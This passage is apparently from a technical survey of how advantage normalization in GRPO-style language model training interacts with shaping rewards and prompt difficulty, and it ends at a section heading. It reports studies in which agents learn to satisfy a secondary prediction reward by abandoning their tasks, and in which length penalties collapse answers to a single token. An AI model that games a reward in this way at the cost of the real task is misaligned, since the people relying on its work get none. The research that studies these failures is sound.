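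$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \frac{\sqrt{12}}{2} = \sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$$

The weight $\alpha$ cancels out even if the spread is uneven, but the figure of 1.73 depends on an even spread. A correct answer also gets +1.73 when only two out of eight answers are correct, so being the shortest of many correct answers counts as much as solving a fairly hard problem.

In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, a correct answer's advantage is about 0.5 with centring and 1 with standardizing. In the all-correct group, the shortest answer's advantage is $\alpha/2$ with centring, or $\alpha$ times that of the correct answer in the split group. With standardizing, it is 1.73 times that answer's advantage. Centred training would need a penalty weight $\alpha$ of about 1.73 to push as hard towards brevity, but Arora and Zanette keep $\alpha$ below 1 so that a correct answer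 always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

The experiments trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, for 100 steps with eight answers per prompt. With standardized advantages, length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply with it. The paper's own method uses RLOO advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, and there $\alpha$ does control the trade-off between length and accuracy.

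| $\alpha$ | MATH-500: accuracy | Average tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.3% | 4,044 | 92.6% | 1,626 |
| 0 | 92.7% | 3,340 | 93.6% | 1,346 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 2,824 | 91.7% | 813 |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 1,978 | 88.9% | 249 |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 1,719 | 82.3% | 106 |

A penalty of 0.4 causes a loss of about ten points even without the division, so a much stronger push, which developers cannot weaken by lowering $\alpha$, unsurprisingly does more harm.

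### Agents that learn to be predictable

The opposite tie, in which every attempt fails, is common when agents attempt long tasks. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A successful attempt earns 10 points and a failed one earns nothing, and each group has four attempts of up to 50 steps. At every step the agent also predicts features of what it will observe next, such as its location. A program scores the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent receives

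$$\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the score at step $t$. Over a whole attempt these rewards add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, because the intermediate scores cancel. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the prediction reward can therefore change an attempt's total by at most 0.1, which looks negligible next to 10 points for success.

The limit on the total gives little protection here, because the training software standardizes the rewards of individual steps. It pools all the steps in a group, up to 200 values, and divides by the pool's standard deviation. The largest possible advantage in a pool of 200 is about 14, and Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9 in either direction in all-fail groups. Changing $\lambda$ made no consistent difference. The advantages peaked in size at 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 for $\lambda$ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs collapsed.

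With $\lambda = 0.1$, the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B rose to 34.4% at training step 25, then fell to zero by step 85. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed. By the end, the models' predictions were always right, but they used all 50 steps allowed in every attempt and never completed a task. In a replay, a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 21% and 4.6 for a healthy agent. The paper's title refers to the philosophical puzzle of why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

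The collapse reinforces itself because the agent succeeds less often as it spends more time in predictable places, so more groups fail completely and the prediction reward determines more of the update. In the two runs where Wang logged the share of groups that failed completely, it rose to 100% and stayed there.

The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B, first averaged over the last six checks during training and then, where available, over 140 games with the finished model.

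| Training | Late in training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| $\lambda = 0.03$ | 0.0% | – |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.0% | – |
| $\lambda = 0.1$, reduced to zero early | 40.1% | – |
| $\lambda = 0.1$, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$, each reward normalized separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |
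| $\lambda = 0.1$, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse completely. Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented it. Wang calls this a partial rescue, but the finished model came within about two points of the run without a prediction reward. Reducing $\lambda$ to zero worked only if it reached zero before the decline began. Once a model had collapsed, it did not recover after 50 more steps without the division. The prediction reward never helped, even when a remedy kept it from doing damage.

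An inflated shaping term doesn't always destroy the policy. All these runs, including those without a prediction reward, had a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions, which the division inflates in the same way. When Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% but not to zero. The policy seems to collapse fully only when the agent can raise a secondary reward by giving up on the task. Most of these results come from single runs of one model family.

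### Filtering on the combined score

Discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, as DAPO does, removes these ties, but only if the filter compares correctness. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) examines a training library that lets the user choose which score the filter compares. DAPO's published recipe uses accuracy. If a developer selects the combined score instead, eight wrong answers of different lengths get different scores, so the group passes the filter. Yu calls the resulting advantages "phantom advantages".

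The test reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus $\lambda$ times the answer's length in units of 512 characters, capped at one unit. Yu trained Qwen2.5 models for 40 steps with five answers per prompt and $\lambda = 0.3$, setting the advantages of filtered groups to zero. The GSM8K figures average four runs, and the others come from one run each.

| Groups excluded from training | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B model | MATH, 7B model |
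|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.5% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| None | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with equal combined scores | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with equal correctness | 75.4% | 52.4% | 64.7% |

While training was still healthy, the combined-score filter excluded about two of the 32 groups in a batch, and the correctness filter excluded 16 to 24. Coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5 led to the same collapse on GSM8K. With a coefficient of 0.5 and no filter, the average answer shrank to one token.

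Yu then used DAPO's training code, which deletes filtered groups and samples new prompts, and changed only the score that the filter compared. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 76.3% when the filter used accuracy. It fell to 16.0% when the filter used the combined score, and the software gave no warning during that run. The accuracy filter required one extra round of sampling in 29 of the 40 steps, while the combined-score filter never required any.

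Filtering on correctness requires extra sampling and discards most of what the model could learn from the shaping term. It removes even the groups in which every answer is correct, where the model could readily learn to be brief. In the successful run, the average answer grew from 271 to 310 tokens despite the length penalty.

As in ALFWorld, the outcome depended on which answers the shaping term favoured. Yu reversed the penalty so that longer wrong answers scored better and, in a separate test, rewarded wrong answers that ended in the required format. Neither change caused a collapse within 40 steps, with or without a filter. A model rewarded for longer or better-formatted wrong answers can keep working through the problem, which it can't do in a one-token answer. These were single runs, so they don't show that such rewards are safe over longer training.

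### Correct answers with negative advantages

Even in mixed groups, a shaping term can turn a correct answer's advantage negative. If a share $\hat p$ of the group's answers is correct, a correct answer's centred advantage is

$$(1 - \hat p) + \lambda(s_i - \bar s)$$

A correct answer gets a negative advantage when its shortfall from the group's average secondary score, multiplied by $\lambda$, is larger than the share of wrong answers. This is most likely on easy prompts, where few answers are wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and any answer within a length limit earns a bonus of 0.5. Of eight answers, six are correct and short, one is correct but long, and one is wrong but short. The long correct answer gets no bonus, which puts it 0.4375 below the average bonus. That is more than the share of wrong answers, 1/8, so its centred advantage is −0.31 and its standardized advantage is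 −0.90.

In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) regard this as a basic conflict in theorem proving, where a program can check with certainty whether a proof is valid. They say that to avoid it, many developers use only the pass/fail reward. However, the negative advantage is not necessarily an error, because the long proof earned less than the policy's average and making it less likely raises the combined reward. The problem is that dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the penalty. If all eight answers are correct and only one misses the length limit, that answer gets −2.65 however small the length bonus is, the same as a single wrong answer among seven correct ones.

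In GDEPO, correctness determines the sign of the advantage and secondary rewards change only its size, at least when the group's accuracy is below a threshold. As with CoRPO, an answer with a positive advantage doesn't necessarily become more likely. If short proofs get larger positive advantages than long ones, the long ones can still become less likely on average. Yan and colleagues report an 84% improvement on PutnamBench, a set of very hard competition problems, but their method also resamples failed prompts and takes extra training steps on them.

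### Dropping the division

Without the division, the coefficient keeps its intended meaning in every group. Yu repeated the MATH experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO's advantages. Accuracy reached 67.5% without a filter and 63.9% with the combined-score filter, compared with zero in both cases with standardized advantages. Wang found the same on WebShop, a simulated online store that gives partial credit for a purchase. Adding the prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. Because of partial credit, few groups tie exactly on the main reward, so a filter for unanimous groups would have helped little.

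This failure occurs only when the division is within the group. In single ALFWorld runs with the prediction reward, RLOO reached 40.6% and a method that divides by a batch-wide standard deviation reached 48.4%. Neither collapsed, although each finished a few points below its run without the prediction reward.

With this remedy, a small but useful reward loses the extra weight that the division gives it. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs on a tool-calling benchmark.

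| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to choose tools about as well as before but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another likely reason is that the format reward's range is a sixth of the correctness reward's, so it had little influence once advantages were no longer inflated in groups that tied on correctness. A larger coefficient on the format reward might have fixed that, but they didn't report trying one.

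### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, standardizes each reward within the group before adding them. With a main reward and one shaping term, the sum is

$$A_i = w_1 A_i^{\text{main}} + w_2 A_i^{\text{shaping}}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights. The software then normalizes these sums across the whole batch to keep their overall scale steady. If the answers tie on correctness, $A_i^{\text{main}}$ is zero and the weight $w_2$ survives. In the example with four wrong answers, a weight of 0.1 gives the shortest +0.134 before the batch step, compared with +1.34 under GRPO and +0.03 with centring.

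Liu and colleagues give a different reason for using GDPO. Suppose a prompt has two answers and two pass/fail rewards, and one answer earns neither reward. GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other answer earns one reward or both, while GDPO doubles them if it earns both. Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO produces useful advantages when three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but with equal weights the standardized scores for the two rewards cancel exactly.

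GDPO discards the size of differences within each reward. Lengths that differ by five tokens count as much as lengths that differ by 500, so a shaping term still affects training when the answers barely differ. Wang blames this for the poor result in the ALFWorld table, where a GDPO-style method avoided collapse but finished 15 points below the run with no prediction reward. A second run finished about nine points below its own comparison. The tool-calling results were better, perhaps because learning the format helped and predicting observations did not.

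Results on mathematics were mixed. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1% under GRPO but only to 29.4% under GDPO, which also left fewer answers over the limit. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% under GRPO and to 53.1% under GDPO. Under both methods, the smaller model learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the larger model exceeded the limit, even under GDPO, where the weight does not cancel. A reward that is much easier to earn than the main one can therefore dominate early training for reasons unrelated to the standard deviation.

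### Shaping only the correct answers

Another remedy is to give the secondary reward only when the main task succeeds. Every answer in an all-wrong group then gets the same reward, so the group produces no gradient. When Liu and colleagues did this with the length bonus, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. But the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO.

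Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that any smoothly varying length term on wrong answers makes training collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with groups of 16. Correct answers received a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and wrong answers had a length term with weight $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
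| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. That run used the reward from *GRPO-LEAD* (2025), which gives every wrong answer a flat −1 and lets length affect only correct ones, and it fell to 55.8%. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to advantages in all-wrong groups, which they say grow without limit as lengths converge. But their own calculation for groups of two gives exactly 1, and the group size limits how large any standardized advantage can be. The formula they print for these runs also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which would work against the collapse they observed.

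All-correct groups are a simpler explanation. A prompt with a 95% success rate produces an all-correct group of 16 about 44% of the time. The correctness rewards then tie, so the brevity bonus determines every advantage, regardless of its coefficient. Arora and Zanette's failed run with standardized advantages also applied its length penalty only to correct answers. Restricting the penalty this way therefore removes the problem on hard prompts but not on easy ones.

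To deal with this second kind of collapse, Lee and colleagues propose ACOER, which adjusts the bonus during training. Its coefficient starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% if accuracy has fallen by two points or more over the last 100 steps. The method also compares the length of each correct answer with a budget that tracks the recent average for correct answers. The model finished at 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens per answer, a 62% reduction. Training on correctness alone kept accuracy at 88.8% and cut length by 26%. ACOER's additional shortening reduced accuracy on the hardest problems from 78.4% to 74.6%.

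Lowering the coefficient cannot weaken the secondary reward's pressure in an all-correct group, because the division in normalization cancels the coefficient. This safeguard therefore works only through its effect on mixed groups. ACOER's result also comes from a single run, and a fixed bonus survived one of two runs.

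## Difficulty bias: how much each prompt counts

With a pass/fail reward and no shaping term, all the correct answers in a group share one advantage and all the wrong answers share another. Dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies both advantages by the same factor, so it changes the prompt's influence relative to the other prompts in the batch but not the comparison between answers within the group.

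### The size of the update on one prompt

Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction in which the parameters must move to make answer $i$ more likely. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the averages of $g_i$ over the correct and the wrong answers. With centring, each correct answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ and each wrong one $-k/G$, so the update from the group is

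$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k\cdot\frac{G-k}{G}\,\bar g_+ - (G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G}\,\bar g_-\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$$

The fraction on the right is the variance $\sigma^2$ of the group's rewards. GRPO divides every advantage by $\sigma$, which leaves

$$\sigma\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Both updates point from the wrong answers towards the correct ones. This contrast is multiplied by the group's variance if the update isn't divided by the group's standard deviation, and by the standard deviation if it is. The formulas leave out clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over answer length. Bay and Yearick call the second formula the group-standard-deviation identity. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had earlier written both updates in this form in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

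In a group of eight answers with one correct, the reward variance is 0.109 and the standard deviation is 0.331. With four correct, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the contrast is equally long in both groups, the evenly split group's update is 2.3 times as large as the other group's without division by the standard deviation, and 1.5 times as large with it.

### The objective that GRPO climbs

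By the earlier calculation, the expected update for a prompt is $(a_1 - a_0)\nabla p$, where $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the average advantages of a correct and a wrong answer. In a large group, the mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so for standardized advantages

$$a_1 - a_0 = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} + \frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

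This is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$. With large groups, GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, while Dr. GRPO and RLOO perform it on the average of $p$. The function $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rises from 0 at $p = 0$ to $\pi$ at $p = 1$ and is steepest at the two ends.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that statisticians have long used this function to even out estimation error. A success rate estimated from $G$ answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. After the arcsine transformation, the error is about the same at every $p$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this also makes training more stable.

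Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, place several training methods in the same framework. One of them is rejection sampling, which draws answers, throws away the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over correct answers is $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$. With $M$ answers per prompt, and no update when all of them fail, the weight on $\nabla p$ is

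$$\frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}$$

which approaches $1/p$ as $M$ grows. At $p = 0.05$, the weight is 6.7 with eight answers and 20 in the limit, so rejection sampling climbs $\log p$ only approximately. Dividing the centred advantage by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give an objective close to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

### Larger weights but smaller updates

Two published descriptions of GRPO can seem to contradict each other, but both are right because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, write that dividing by the standard deviation gives higher weights to questions that are too easy or too hard. Bay and Yearick write that the model learns the most from an evenly split group.

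The weight is the factor in front of $\nabla p$, and it determines how much a small rise in the success rate adds to the objective. The total push is how far the prompt moves the parameters. The two differ because a success rate near 0 or 1 changes little when the parameters change. By the first formula in this section, $\nabla p$ in a large group is $p(1-p)$ times the contrast, so if the contrast has length one, the push is the weight times $p(1-p)$.

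| Success rate | Weight: Dr. GRPO | Weight: GRPO | Push: Dr. GRPO | Push: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.59 | 0.048 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.59 | 0.048 | 0.218 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, which gives a prompt with a 5% or 95% success rate 2.3 times the weight of one at 50%. The 50% prompt still gets the largest push under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which omits this division. Its push is 5.3 times that of the 5% prompt under Dr. GRPO and 2.3 times under GRPO, so the division narrows the lead of medium prompts over easy and hard ones but doesn't eliminate it.

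These figures are for large groups. In a group of eight, a prompt with $p = 0.05$ usually gives a unanimous group and no update. Averaging GRPO's update over all possible groups of eight gives a weight of 2.47 at $p = 0.05$ and 1.86 at $p = 0.5$, a ratio of 1.33 instead of the 2.3 for large groups. The medium prompt's push is then 3.9 times the hard one's. A prompt's weight never exceeds $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, the advantage of a lone correct answer, however hard the prompt is.

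Sampling more answers per prompt makes Dr. GRPO's update less noisy without changing its expected direction, whereas under GRPO it also shifts weight towards very easy and very hard prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO's average update reaches 95% of its large-group size with 11 answers per group at $p = 0.5$, 36 at $p = 0.1$ and 69 at $p = 0.05$. They present these figures as a guide to choosing the group size, but the guide is useful only to a developer who wants the arcsine objective, since one who wants to maximize the average success rate has no reason to make up the shortfall.

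### The shift on real problems

How much the division matters in practice depends on how many prompts lie near the extremes. Bay and Yearick added up the push from every Big-Math problem and calculated the share from each range of difficulty.

| Problems | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Success rate from 40% to 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

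With groups of eight, a common size, the extreme problems contributed 14.3% of the total push under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO. The division therefore moves less than 3% of the total push to the extremes, about a quarter of the shift with large groups. The calculation assumes that the contrast between correct and wrong answers is the same size on every problem, which may not be true in a language model.

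The figures for groups of eight come from the simulation of 6,000 prompts mentioned earlier. Each simulated prompt has a single parameter, its log-odds of success, with a starting value drawn from the Big-Math success rates. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started hardest averaged a success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

The simulation confirms the formulas, but it is weak evidence about language models. Each prompt has its own parameter, so progress on one does not affect the others, and a prompt's weight is in effect a learning rate for that prompt alone. GRPO's step is larger than Dr. GRPO's on every prompt by a factor of $1/\sigma$, which is at least two, so at the same learning rate some of GRPO's lead would come from faster training overall. Bay and Yearick say that a full training run of a language model is the natural next test, and that nobody yet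 knows whether the extra weight on hard prompts helps a model generalize.

### A bias or a choice

Liu and colleagues call the effect a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but that developers usually do it over a whole batch, which scales every question by the same factor. Normalizing within each question gives questions different weights in the objective.

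If the goal is the highest average success rate, this is a bias in the strict sense, because GRPO's expected update is not the gradient of that average. The difference matters when prompts compete. Suppose an update would raise a hard prompt's success rate from 5% to 6% and lower a medium prompt's from 50% to 48.5%. The average falls, so by Dr. GRPO's objective the change is a loss. On the arcsine scale the hard prompt gains 0.044 and the medium one loses 0.030, so by GRPO's large-group objective it is an improvement. (With groups of eight, the hard prompt's weight is only 1.33 times the medium one's, and the change is a loss again.)

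Davis and Recht doubt that the question has a general answer. All these objectives rise whenever $p$ rises, so with a single prompt they describe the same problem. With many prompts and a model flexible enough to solve all of them, they also share the same optimum, a success rate of 1 on every prompt. In that case, the choice can affect only the path training takes. They compare the dispute to the one between logistic and hinge loss, two ways of penalizing errors when training a classifier. With enough data, both give similar classifiers, and which is better depends on the task. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation to plain $p$, but they don't claim that plain $p$ always works best.

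Their argument is weakest for the prompts that matter most here. A language model does not solve every problem during training, and it gets a limited number of updates, so where it ends up depends largely on the path training takes.

Treating the division as part of the objective also affects where a KL penalty should be applied. Some software subtracts the penalty from each answer's reward before computing advantages. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that this changes the objective under GRPO, because the division rescales the penalty along with the reward. When the answers tie on correctness, the penalty's coefficient would cancel, as any shaping term's would. They compute the advantages from the checker's verdicts alone and add the penalty afterwards. In their experiments, training collapsed when the penalty was subtracted from the reward first.

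### The division as an adaptive step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division without using the arcsine objective. A gradient step relies on the slope at its starting point, so the faster the slope changes, the shorter the step should be. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, and a standard rule sets the step size to one over an upper bound on the curvature.

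Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is near 0 or 1, it is almost flat as a function of the parameters, so a longer step is safe. This bound holds only at the start of a step, so they use a looser bound, proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, to cover the step's whole length. GRPO divides the gradient by this same square root.

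They then compare guarantees on how quickly training reaches a point where the gradient is small. GRPO's guarantee is better than plain centring's if 2.5 times the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 1. This requires an average below 0.4, the standard deviation of a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. In their GSM8K runs, the factor ended at 0.28 on an easy set of problems and 0.45 on a hard one. The guarantees are upper bounds, so a better one does not prove that GRPO learns faster.

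The proof assumes a simplified policy, one correct answer per prompt, exact gradients and known success rates. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are perpendicular, so that an update on one prompt leaves the others unchanged. The charge of bias matters when prompts compete, which this last assumption rules out. The defence and the objection therefore apply to different situations, and a real training run may move from one to the other. Ge and colleagues measured the angles while training on GSM8K and found the gradients nearly perpendicular at the start but increasingly aligned or opposed later.

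Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easy and hard GSM8K problems separately, with three random seeds and groups of eight. All methods subtracted the group mean and used the learning rate that worked best without division. The table gives accuracy after 500 steps, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
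| Group standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The methods performed about equally for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO led plain centring by about seven points on the hard problems, and the gap then narrowed to three. Ge and colleagues explain that early in training the prompts with mixed groups have similar success rates, so the division barely changes their relative weights. The division helps once the success rates spread out.

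The divisor in the batch-wide row scales all prompts in a batch equally, so its gain of 1.0 to 1.6 points over no division cannot come from weighting prompts by difficulty. That leaves 1.1 to 2.6 points for the group divisor. This gain is modest compared with the variation between seeds, but surprisingly large given that, in groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5.

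The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are less clear. Ge and colleagues trained it on the harder MATH problems and tested it on AMC, a set of competition problems. GRPO finished about two points ahead of the batch-wide divisor and six ahead of no division, but they ran only one seed. In a three-seed experiment on 256 problems, 68% of which the model could already solve, final accuracy on those same problems was 85.9% with the group divisor, 85.4% with the batch-wide one and 86.1% with none. Results varied by 0.6 points between seeds. Ge and colleagues' explanation is that few prompts still gave mixed groups, and those that did had similar success rates.

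The paper's own variant, IS-GRPO, had the best result in that experiment, at 87.1%. It keeps the division but draws prompts with probability proportional to a running estimate of their standard deviation, so it rarely picks prompts that the model always or never solves. The sampling multiplies a prompt's weight by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the division multiplies it by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so with exact gradients the two cancel and the expected update points along the gradient of the average success rate, as in Dr. GRPO. The result supports sampling more from prompts with mixed groups, but not the extra weight that GRPO puts on prompts the model almost always or almost never solves.

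### Choosing the weights deliberately

If every method implies some weighting, a developer can choose the weighting first and derive the method from it. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a recipe. Pick an increasing function $F(p)$ to maximize, estimate $p$ by the group's share of correct answers $\hat p$, and set the advantage to

$$A_i = F'(\hat p)\,(r_i - \hat p)$$

Setting $F(p) = p$ gives plain centring, and $F(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt p$ gives GRPO. The recipe is exact only for large groups, because $F'(\hat p)$ is a biased estimate of $F'(p)$ when there are few answers. Davis and Recht describe a related construction that chooses a separate pair of advantages for each possible number of correct answers, which can match some objectives exactly with a finite group.

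The table shows the weight $F'(p)$ for several objectives. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

| Objective $F(p)$ | Weight | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 |
| $\arcsin\sqrt p + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | 4.36 | 1 | 0.23 |
| $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
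| $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ | 21.1 | 4 | 21.1 |
| Pass@8 | $8(1-p)^7$ | 5.59 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Multiplying GRPO's advantages by $1 - \hat p$ gives the third row. This keeps almost all of the extra weight on hard prompts and removes the harder-to-justify extra weight on easy ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find it effectively equivalent to the prioritized sampling that Moonshot used for Kimi 1.5, which draws problems more often when the model fails them more often. They interpret the added term $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as a reward for uncertainty. This reward keeps some probability on other answers, which may include new ways to solve a problem.

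Pass@8 gives the least weight to prompts that the model can already solve. If the model solves a prompt 50% of the time, at least one of eight attempts almost always succeeds, so raising that rate further barely increases pass@8.

### Maximum likelihood

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for $\log p$. A classifier trained on labelled examples normally maximizes the log-probability of the correct label. They see no reason to use a different objective just because the model reasons before it answers and only a checker can tell whether the answer is right. They also expand the logarithm as a series,

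$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Maximizing $\log p$ therefore amounts to raising pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on together, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term.

Their method, MaxRL, divides the centred advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation and skips groups with no correct answer. The table compares the advantages in a group of eight answers. The first number in each cell is for a correct answer and the second for a wrong one.

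| Correct answers | Centred | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.88, −0.13 | +2.65, −0.38 | +7, −1 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.13, −0.88 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.14, −1 |

With $G$ answers per prompt, MaxRL exactly follows the first $G-1$ terms of the series on average, so a larger group brings the objective closer to $\log p$. As $G$ goes to infinity, the push approaches $1-p$, which keeps growing as prompts get harder. A finite group weakens the push on hard prompts. With 16 answers per prompt, the push is about 0.5 at both $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.5$.

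Davis and Recht question the analogy with labelled data, saying that $\log p$ is a true maximum-likelihood objective only if each prompt has a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating the final result as the answer and the reasoning as a hidden step toward it. This works well for a mathematics question with one numerical result but is less natural for a programming task, where many different programs pass the tests.

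Tajwar and colleagues tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also train directly on $\log p$. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched direct training, while ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress because the untrained classifier was rarely right. They then trained a very small model, with about 3 million parameters, to solve mazes. After 9,000 steps, MaxRL with four answers per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

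In a test on GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter language model was trained for 50 passes over the same problems. MaxRL improved more slowly at first than RLOO and GRPO, which peaked after about ten passes, but it overtook them at around thirty. In the larger experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. Across four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on a single attempt. Its advantage was clearer over many attempts. Its pass@k beat both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts to reach the same pass@k.

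These comparisons change the weight on both easy and hard prompts. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that GRPO's rising weight near $p = 1$ contributes to its loss of variety, because training keeps pushing on problems the model has nearly mastered. They did not test this separately. The third objective in the table of weights would be a good comparison, since it removes the extra weight on easy prompts without weighting hard ones as heavily as $\log p$ does.

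MaxRL is also more sensitive to checker errors. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the checker passes one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of +7, more than two and a half times what GRPO would give it. As proposed, MaxRL applies only to pass/fail rewards. *RL2ML* (2026) builds a family of objectives between $p$ and $\log p$, so a developer could choose a weighting less extreme than $1/p$ and still know exactly which objective training with finite groups optimizes.

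### Curricula on the arcsine scale

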